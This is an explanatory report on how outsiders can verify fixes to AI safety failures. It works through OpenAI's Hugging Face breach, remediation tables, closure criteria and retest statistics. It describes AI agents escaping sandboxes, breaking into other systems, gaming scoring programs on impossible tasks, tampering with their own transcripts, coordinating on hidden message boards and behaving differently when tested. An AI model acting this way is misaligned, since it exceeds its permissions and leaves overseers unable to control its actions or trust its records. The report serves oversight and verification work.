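# Independent verification that AI safety failures have been fixed

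## What it means to verify that an AI safety failure has been fixed

Verification of remediation means checking that a company has corrected a known fault and that the correction holds. In AI safety, the companies are the developers of the most capable models, and the faults are safety failures, meaning events or findings in which an AI system or its safeguards caused serious harm or could have caused it. Examples include an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, and a test result showing that a model will give weapons instructions to anyone who words the request cleverly, even if nobody outside the company ever did so. Remediation is everything the developer does to correct a safety failure and stop it from recurring. A corrective action is one step in remediation, such as retraining the model. The verifier is whoever does the checking, and verification is independent when the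 verifier is someone other than the developer.

In 2026, AI agents under test attacked business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to assessment by outside auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI, and the company then published a plan of fixes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups them under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Checking such a plan requires statements that can be tested against evidence. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, used the term "verifiable claim" for a falsifiable statement on which evidence can bear. "Agents in this test environment cannot reach the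 public internet" is such a claim, but "We have fixed the problem" hardly qualifies, because nobody knows what would count against it.

### How developers build, test and use a frontier model before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the best that exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. The developer first trains the model to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Further training then shapes its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Many frontier models now run as agents,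 which means that software gives them tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they work through a task over many steps.

Evaluators test a model throughout its development by giving it questions or staged scenarios and studying what it does. In red-teaming, they deliberately try to get around its safeguards, for instance with role-play or repeated questioning (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Developers also use new models inside the company well before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes research tasks in which models have substantial access to tools, computing power and internal infrastructure. A safety failure can therefore happen in a model the public has never heard of. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint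 could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

AI developers use several kinds of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Sandboxes are isolated test environments that let an agent act freely on a few computers but cut it off from everything else; OpenAI uses them for some of its training and evaluation. Monitoring software, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and alerts staff when something looks wrong. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while the other safeguards are code and settings outside the model, maintained by particular teams. This difference matters when assessing how far a fix reaches or how long it will last.

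### Corrective actions and the evidence they leave

A developer that wants to correct a safety failure has a fairly small repertoire, and each option leaves its own traces for a verifier.

- It can retrain the model. Afterwards there is a new checkpoint, the data that went into the retraining, and test results from before and after. Sometimes the useful change is to take something away: OpenAI found that its training had at times rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports. In that case a verifier would look for a corrected scoring program. None of this material shows directly what the model learned.
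- It can add a filter or a monitor. That leaves code, a setting for how suspicious something must look before the program reacts, and logs of what it caught. An outsider can test a public filter simply by sending the bad requests again.
- It can tighten containment. OpenAI promised to isolate its sandboxes, restrict their internet access and control who can reach the model weights, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The traces are network settings and access permissions, plus the results of any deliberate attempt to break out.
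- It can change a procedure. CyberScoop describes a new OpenAI rule under which staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem and unresolved problems automatically pause the work. The written rule is weak evidence on its own. Alert logs with times on them are better, and best of all is the record of what people did the first time an alert went off in earnest.
- It can withdraw the model. NVIDIA's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, mentions rolling a model back to a previous version or ending its availability. Anyone can see that a public service has stopped. Whether the company still uses the model internally is visible only in its access and usage records.

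Repairing the damage from one incident and preventing the next are separate jobs, and some experimental evidence supports treating them separately. *AIR* (2026) describes an automated incident-response system for AI agents. When the researchers removed its structured repair step and left the agent to clean up after itself, repairs succeeded much less often. When they removed the step that writes a new safety rule after each incident, the same incidents recurred at a significantly higher rate. A developer could repair the damage well but neglect prevention, and outsiders would struggle to notice for a while.

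### Four questions about a fix

"Is it fixed?" bundles together four questions:

1. Did the developer carry out the corrective action?
2. Does the action stop the original failure?
3. Does the same fault exist elsewhere?
4. Will the fix last when the developer next updates the model?

A small case that OpenAI disclosed helps distinguish them. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. Suppose a developer in this position retrains the model on such instructions and also removes agents' permission to switch off alerts.

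A verifier can confirm that the promised changes were made by inspecting the permission settings on the machines where agents run and the data used in the retraining. Brundage and colleagues (2026) call this "verification", which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and use "evaluation" for measuring how a system behaves. Checking a fix takes both, because the settings and data could be exactly as promised and the agent might still silence an alert another way, for example by filling the disk that stores the logs.

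To verify a fix, someone has to recreate the situation that led to the failure and observe what the model does. One run without a failure proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same instruction each time. If the failure occurs once in 200 runs, a test of 20 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. OpenAI found that models with a strong habit of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Replaying old records avoids part of this difficulty. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI ran a new review system over records from the Hugging Face incident and reported that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is decent evidence about the review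 system, but it cannot show what the agents would have tried next if something had stopped them.

A fault's extent of condition is how far it exists in other models, systems or teams. In the Slack example, another team may run agents under the old permissions, and a second model with similar training may misread similar instructions. A different instruction, such as "keep quiet while I am in this meeting", could also produce the same result. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluation results at one level of scope may not carry over to another, so passing a test on one part of a system does not establish how far the fault extends. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with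 four firms*. The 80 incidents may have many different causes, but if anything like that number is confirmed, a fix aimed only at the route the agents took to Hugging Face would address a small part of what went wrong.

How long a fix lasts depends heavily on where it is made. Retraining changes one model's weights, so a successor trained from scratch will not inherit the fix unless the developer repeats the work. A changed permission setting carries over to a new model, but it lasts only until an engineer restores the old setting, perhaps for good reasons. OpenAI turns known failures into tests that it reruns on each new generation of models to check whether old faults have returned. It also acknowledges that the evidence justifying confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next, partly because a newer model can recognize that a test is artificial when an older model did not.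 Brundage and colleagues (2026) think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding should include its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold.

Public statements make the four questions easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring of the agents it trains. If true, this answers the question of whether OpenAI carried out the action, but it provides very little evidence about the other three.

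### How this differs from investigations, pre-release tests and audits

An incident investigation establishes what happened and why. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models had done, and two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI confined METR's investigation to the single week of the attack, though the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. Ottenheimer (2026), who criticises the arrangement in *METR DFIR Role*, adds that the agreed scope excluded both the mitigations and the effectiveness of safeguards. If so, the fullest outside account of the incident provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the failure. The account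 is still useful to a verifier, who cannot judge a fix without knowing the cause.

Pre-release evaluation assesses whether a model is safe enough to release, whatever its history. It overlaps with verification of remediation when testing exposes a problem, the developer changes something and the evaluators test again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage and colleagues (2026) note that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety issues before release that developers then addressed. In such cases, the retest of the particular issue is verification of remediation, and the rest of the evaluation is broader. Pre-release evaluation is also tied to a release date, so it is poorly suited to failures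 in training or internal use.

A routine compliance audit takes place on a schedule and compares a company's conduct with a set of rules, often its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits of their compliance with it, according to the commentator amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Such an audit could miss an unrepaired fault, because a company can comply fully with a framework that never mentions the fault. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority, so auditors have less to measure against.

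### Who can do the checking

An external auditor is a for-profit or nonprofit private organisation outside the developer that checks the developer's claims. It usually works under a contract with the developer.

An embedded evaluator also belongs to an outside private organisation, but works inside the developer with access to internal systems, ideally close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements under this name in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, which would suit checking fixes well.

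On-site regulator staff are government employees stationed at or permanently assigned to one company, such as the resident examiners at large banks. According to a security consultant in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Anthropic has compared its embedded researchers to these examiners. The consultant thought the comparison unflattering because banks get whole teams of examiners, while METR had placed six people at Anthropic. Banks are also legally required to accept examiners, whereas AI companies host embedded evaluators voluntarily.

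The developer checks its own fixes before any of these people do. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of what they build and close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts. Developers also want to release products, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. The months before the Hugging Face breach suggest that a developer may notice a problem and still not act on it. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team saw models escaping to the open internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued after a monitoring alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signals that the company failed to act on.

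Still, a developer's own assurance is worth having. Its staff can test every checkpoint and catch weaknesses during training, when they are easier to correct. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour as training proceeds and gives automated auditor agents considerable computing power to search for failures that its fixed tests miss. Few outsiders could match that coverage, but outsiders can build on it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, counts confirmation and robustness among the three main functions of third-party assessments. A confirmatory assessment examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. Confirmation takes fewer resources, but a verifier who does only that will miss any scenario the developer never thought to test.

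## Turning an incident into fixes that can be checked

Checking a fix requires knowing what it was supposed to fix. Medical device manufacturers have had rules for this for decades, and their procedure, called "corrective and preventive action", is a good model of a mature process. Suppose a hospital reports that an infusion pump gave a patient too much of a drug. Replacing that pump is not enough, because the same cause may affect thousands of others. United States regulations require the manufacturer to investigate the cause, using complaints, service records and returned pumps. The manufacturer must then identify a change that would remove the cause, verify that the change works and does not harm the device in some other way, implement it, and keep a record that government inspectors can read. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration rebuilt these regulations around an international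 standard, ISO 13485, which has much the same steps and also requires a later review of whether the action worked.

Adapted to an AI safety failure, the sequence has six steps:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Establish what happened.
3. Find the root cause, meaning the underlying condition that has to change if the failure is not to recur.
4. Determine the extent of condition.
5. Choose corrective actions that address the cause everywhere it exists.
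6. Set closure criteria, the conditions for declaring the failure corrected, before anyone knows the test results.

A developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip the third and fourth steps. OpenAI did something similar in early July 2026, a few days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A first fix that lasted two days

OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to keep agents off the internet unless a task needed it. Agents could still install software through an internal package repository, which many of them shared. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they could not get. Some left notes in the repository asking for help. Other agents found the notes and replied, and by 26 May agents had used the repository to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then.

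On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator rights over the repository. A security alert the next day led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents used the repository so heavily that it crashed.

OpenAI spent the next two days on a fix. It took the compromised repository offline and built a new one, removed the login credentials that agents had shared, and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator rights. Cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again through the new repository less than 47 hours after it started running, and they set up another message board later that day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private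 code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its agents only on 20 July, while investigating an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The fix closed one route to administrator rights. Attempts to regain those rights on 9 July failed, but agents found another way in on 13 July. A verifier who checked only whether OpenAI had made the changes would have passed the fix. But OpenAI had treated the episode only as a software flaw, when its agents' behavior was also a problem. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, even though some of their colleagues had seen it. The main model behind the later attack had been in training while the first board was running.

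In the device procedure's terms, OpenAI had not investigated the root cause or the extent of condition. A fuller investigation might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have given OpenAI a good reason to keep the tests off for longer.

### Preserving the records

Device manufacturers investigating a failure can usually rely on production records and the returned device. The records of an AI incident are less reliable, partly because the agents involved may have been able to alter them.

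OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of the compromised repository on 5 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside account, reports that OpenAI attested that the switch to a new repository on 6 July erased all the messages on the earlier board. These statements could both be true if the old messages survive in the preserved copy. But the investigators saw no messages from between 26 June and 6 July, and only one agent transcript from before the switch. Outsiders therefore know very little about the weeks when staff could have stopped the behaviour early.

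The agents also tampered with their own transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two organisations are describing different logs. A verifier would want to establish early which logs were affected, because a monitor is of little use if its logs are falsified. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, which seems right.

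The most important record may be the model itself. OpenAI encrypted the main model involved and moved it to restricted storage. This was sensible containment, but the outside investigators could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Until that changes, nobody can recreate the failure with the original model and check whether a new safeguard stops it. OpenAI still has the weights, so it could let a few people run the model on an isolated machine, under supervision, for this purpose alone.

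### Establishing what happened

OpenAI conducted its own investigation and brought in outsiders for part of it. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, during three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days. METR lists the seven questions that it agreed with OpenAI:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
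- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

OpenAI formally set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the full report, gives it as 7 to 13 July, as do press accounts. The shorter period is closer to what the investigators could study, since virtually all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded safeguards, remediation, the events in training since May, and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

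Working within those limits, METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

The extra visits improved the evidence. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. Other verifiers could use this method to check whether a developer has handed over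 a complete set of records, instead of relying on the developer's word.

According to METR, it would have been completely infeasible for three people to investigate all this manually in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered some of the attackers. This used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. METR found no case of the analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have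 noticed. More days on site and a model from another developer would have reduced these problems.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. According to METR, the text indicates every redaction that is important to the conclusions. One of these covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which is directly relevant to the root cause.

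### Finding the root cause

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up about 22% of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

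OpenAI also found a deeper cause in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the scoring program rewarded it. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the main model, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. This trend does not fit well with the description of the incident as a rare confluence, although what happened to Hugging Face may have been exceptionally severe.

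The two reports disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task, but mistakenly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how answers were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would do little, and OpenAI would have to change what agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly.

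The incident also had an organisational cause: how staff responded to the early warning signs. OpenAI says it is still reviewing their response, so it published its plan before finishing this part of the investigation.

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating misaligned behaviour, which goes against what developers and users intend. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish the nature of the behaviour, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also examine its causes and the planned fixes, including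 whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address it. The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of what METR proposed.

| What METR proposed | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; the main model was unavailable |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, some with parts missing, and no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
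| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for earlier examples | Origins of the behaviour in training out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for the most thorough investigations | Origins of the behaviour in training out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR allowed for narrower first investigations that would get basic facts out quickly, and its work at OpenAI is a good example. But most of OpenAI's alignment fixes depend on an account of how training produced the behaviour, and that account comes only from OpenAI.

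### How far the fault extends

OpenAI's investigation found several signs that the fault was not confined to one model. OpenAI reviewed millions of past agent runs and found that some of its other models had also learned, in rare cases, to improvise channels for collaborating. Some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July came from a different internal model and reused keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down the first model would not have stopped them. After OpenAI had recorded the whole model family as shut down on 23 July, it found another copy still in use and switched it off on 29 July.

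METR and OpenAI left some topics out of their agreement, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR had some evidence on this question from elsewhere. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents, across several major developers, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

This step can take a lot of work. Anthropic, for example, scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It disclosed three of these on 30 July. The fourth had happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. If the company had closed the matter at the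 end of July, it would have missed this case.

The cause was also different. Anthropic had told its model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A verifier would begin by looking for the same mistake in other environments. A configuration check would not be enough at OpenAI, where the agents defeated controls that were in place.

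An outside investigation of Anthropic's incidents would be a useful comparison, but METR does not appear to have published one, so for now both the count of four and the explanation come from Anthropic. METR's home page on 23 October 2026 listed the Hugging Face investigation and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but nothing on the test incidents. A list of METR's updates up to 5 November includes nothing on them either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation.

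### OpenAI's corrective actions and who has checked them

OpenAI announced a long list of changes in August. The table groups them and notes any outside check that has become public.

| Corrective action | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Restrict outbound network access, and bar high-risk work from the internet even through other services | None published |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and harden or replace shared services | None published for the new design. JFrog, which makes the repository software, helped reproduce the flaws and validate its patches |
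| Test security regularly with OpenAI's own models | None published |
| Add sensors, tripwires and tools for halting evaluations quickly | None published |
| Have AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and alert staff | Partial. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities |
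| Add training data on safe behaviour, reward honesty, discourage cheating, and set thresholds for intervening in a training run | None published |
| Evaluate alignment throughout development, including in models for internal use only | None published |
| Define which behaviours staff must escalate, who responds, and who can pause work or approve a restart | None published |

Some unpublished checking may have taken place. CrowdStrike helped to identify improvements, but OpenAI does not claim that CrowdStrike tested the finished changes. A group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the remediation. They may have done so carefully, but neither is independent of OpenAI.

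It is also hard to tell how much of the plan was finished. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI writes that it "is narrowing" network access, that sensors "are being deployed" and that it "is developing" tools to halt evaluations. Few items have a completion date. A device manufacturer has to record each change as it takes effect, and an inspector can ask to see the record. A verifier at OpenAI would need a similar record before testing the changes.

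OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an alert had already reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue even though they understood quite well where the alert came from. The rule for pausing work, which gives responders 30 minutes to establish that a severe alarm is false, is therefore more promising than the monitoring changes. Replaying old transcripts cannot show how reliably people will follow this rule at night with an expensive experiment running.

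The October stress test is the closest that any item on the list has come to independent verification. It was run by people who already knew the incident well, and its unfavourable result suggests that they had real freedom to look. A verifier should keep the monitoring item open until OpenAI has dealt with the new vulnerabilities and someone has tested the repairs, although the weaknesses found do not mean that the monitoring is worse than before.

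### Writing closure criteria

Most of OpenAI's announced actions describe general improvements, such as stronger isolation or broader monitoring. To confirm that one is complete, a verifier needs a claim that can be checked, the evidence to test it, and a result that everyone agreed in advance would be sufficient. The table below illustrates this for three of the actions, using criteria written for this report. Neither OpenAI nor METR has proposed these criteria.

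| Announced action | Checkable claim | Evidence | Closure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep high-risk work off the internet | An agent that has taken full control of its own sandbox cannot exchange data with the internet, directly or through any shared service | Live network settings; a list of every service the sandbox can reach; break-out attempts by an outside team using the strongest model available | The team fails to get out in ten working days, and fails again with each of the two isolation layers switched off in turn. It repeats the exercise whenever OpenAI adds a shared service |
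| Monitor agents and respond to alerts | Monitors cover every training run and evaluation in which a frontier model has tools. Responders receive severe alerts within 30 minutes and pause the work unless they establish within another 30 that the alarm is false | Records of all running jobs, compared with the list of monitored jobs; timed alert logs; mock incidents that the outside team plants without warning responders | No unmonitored job for 90 days, and responders pause the work in time in all of 59 mock incidents |
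| Intervene when training reinforces bad behaviour | OpenAI halts or corrects a training run when the rate at which agents probe systems outside their task passes a limit set before the run | The dated limit; the rate at each checkpoint; a sample of cases that the verifier has classified by hand; records of what staff decided | In the next two full training runs, OpenAI acts every time the rate passes the limit. The final models also report the problem in at least 99% of attempts at impossible tasks that OpenAI has not seen |

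The numbers are debatable, but not all arbitrary. If the monitoring and response system failed in one incident in 20, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 59 mock incidents (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), so a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that it succeeds more than 95% of the time, at least in incidents like the mock ones. The outside team's mock incidents should therefore test the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in October, along with some that nobody has yet shown to OpenAI.

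The criterion about switching off each isolation layer comes from OpenAI's own design. Two layers provide much more protection than one only if they fail independently, and testing them together would never reveal that the second layer does nothing. The exercise is repeated after each new shared service because closing one hole in the repository in July left others open.

The training criterion would take much longer to meet than the other two. It needs at least two more training runs, so the failure could stay open for many months while OpenAI keeps developing models. A developer may prefer to close the item once the new scoring programs are in place, but those programs are only evidence that OpenAI took the action, not that it worked. The rate of out-of-bounds behaviour rose gradually during training last time, and nobody can tell from the start of a run whether it will do so again.

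## Testing whether a fix works

A retest compares how a system behaves before and after a fix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the original failure. Suppose an agent deleted customer records from a live database after an engineer had told it to leave the database alone, and the developer then retrained the model. A verifier could test the retraining like this:

1. Rebuild the original task and run the old model on it 200 times. If it deletes records in 30 runs, the baseline failure rate is 15%. If it never deletes any, the rebuilt task lacks whatever set off the failure, and a clean result from the new model would mean nothing.
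2. Run the new model on the same task, with the same tools and instructions.
3. Vary the task. The engineer could word the instruction differently, give it hours before the tempting moment, or ask the agent to protect a folder of backups instead of a database.
4. Run held-out tests, which the developer has not seen and could not have trained the model on.
5. Look for new faults. The retrained model may refuse to work on any database, or ask for permission so often that engineers stop reading its requests.
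6. Repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model or the software around it.

Rebuilding the original task is hard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when past incidents were replayed to test new safeguards, the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way again, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. Sometimes outsiders cannot measure a baseline at all. For example, they cannot test the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

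The closure criteria also have to cover borderline cases, such as an agent that starts a deletion and then stops itself.

### An early retest of face analysis software

One of the earlier published retests covered commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the original audit, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii's Face++, and named the companies. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products got the gender wrong for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but for between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

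Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The researchers ran the same photographs through these versions and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, re-audit |
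|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies that the first audit had named. Across all the photographs, Raji and Buolamwini found error rates of 8.66% for Amazon and 6.60% for Kairos, much higher than the other three companies' rates. Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison group, because they should have improved too if the whole industry had been getting better. But nobody had measured them the first time, so they may have improved from an even worse starting point.

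Using the same photographs made the comparison fair, but the companies knew what kind of test had exposed their errors, so a new version could have improved more on faces like those of the parliamentarians than on faces in general. A second set of photographs that no company knew about would have shown whether this had happened. IBM halved its error rate but still got about one darker-skinned woman in six wrong. Nobody had set a threshold for deciding whether that counted as fixed.

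### How many clean trials are enough

The face analysis errors were so common that a verifier could measure them with a few hundred photographs. The failures that worry AI developers most are much rarer, and a verifier may see none in the retest. Even if every trial is clean, the true failure rate may still be above zero, and showing that it is low takes many trials.

If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials produce no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

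| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero | 5% |

If a fix leaves a 1% failure rate, a test of 100 trials will show no failures more than a third of the time. A verifier needs about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure among them raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1 in 630, and the verifier would then need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back under 1 in 1,000. If the program that scores the trials overlooks half of all failures, the verifier needs twice as many clean trials for the same assurance.

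Showing that a fix has not worked takes far less evidence than showing that it has. If a developer claims that a failure no longer happens, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, and a few dozen trials are enough to find one when the failure rate is still high. This is why journalists and school districts, with no access to a company's internal systems, have been able to show that announced fixes were incomplete, though they could not have shown that a fix was complete.

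The table assumes independent trials, and AI tests often break this assumption. Suppose a verifier writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, for 3,000 trials in total. Runs of the same scenario will tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 3,000 trials carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 5%, not 0.1%. In the extreme case, where every scenario either always passes or always fails, the verifier effectively has only 30 trials and an upper bound of nearly 10%. Adding 30 new scenarios would help much more than running the existing ones another 3,000 times.

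The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. Three thousand English trials without a failure provide little evidence about how the model behaves in Korean, even if the trials are independent.

### Close variants that still fail

Fixes often work on the reported examples but fail on close variants, because developers build them from those examples. A filter may match only the examples' wording. Retraining on a few dozen bad conversations may teach the model to avoid a topic or phrasing they share, rather than the harm. In either case, retesting with the same examples would give a perfect score.

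In January 2026, Elon Musk's social media company X announced limits on the images people could make with Grok, the chatbot built by his AI company xAI. Grok had been mass-producing sexualised images of women, and some children, without their consent. X blocked it from generating such images in public posts and added restrictions in places, which it did not name, where such images are illegal. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes nine reporters' tests of the chatbot after these changes.

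The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented cover stories in which the person pictured had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. A second batch on 27 and 28 January produced 29 images from 43 requests.

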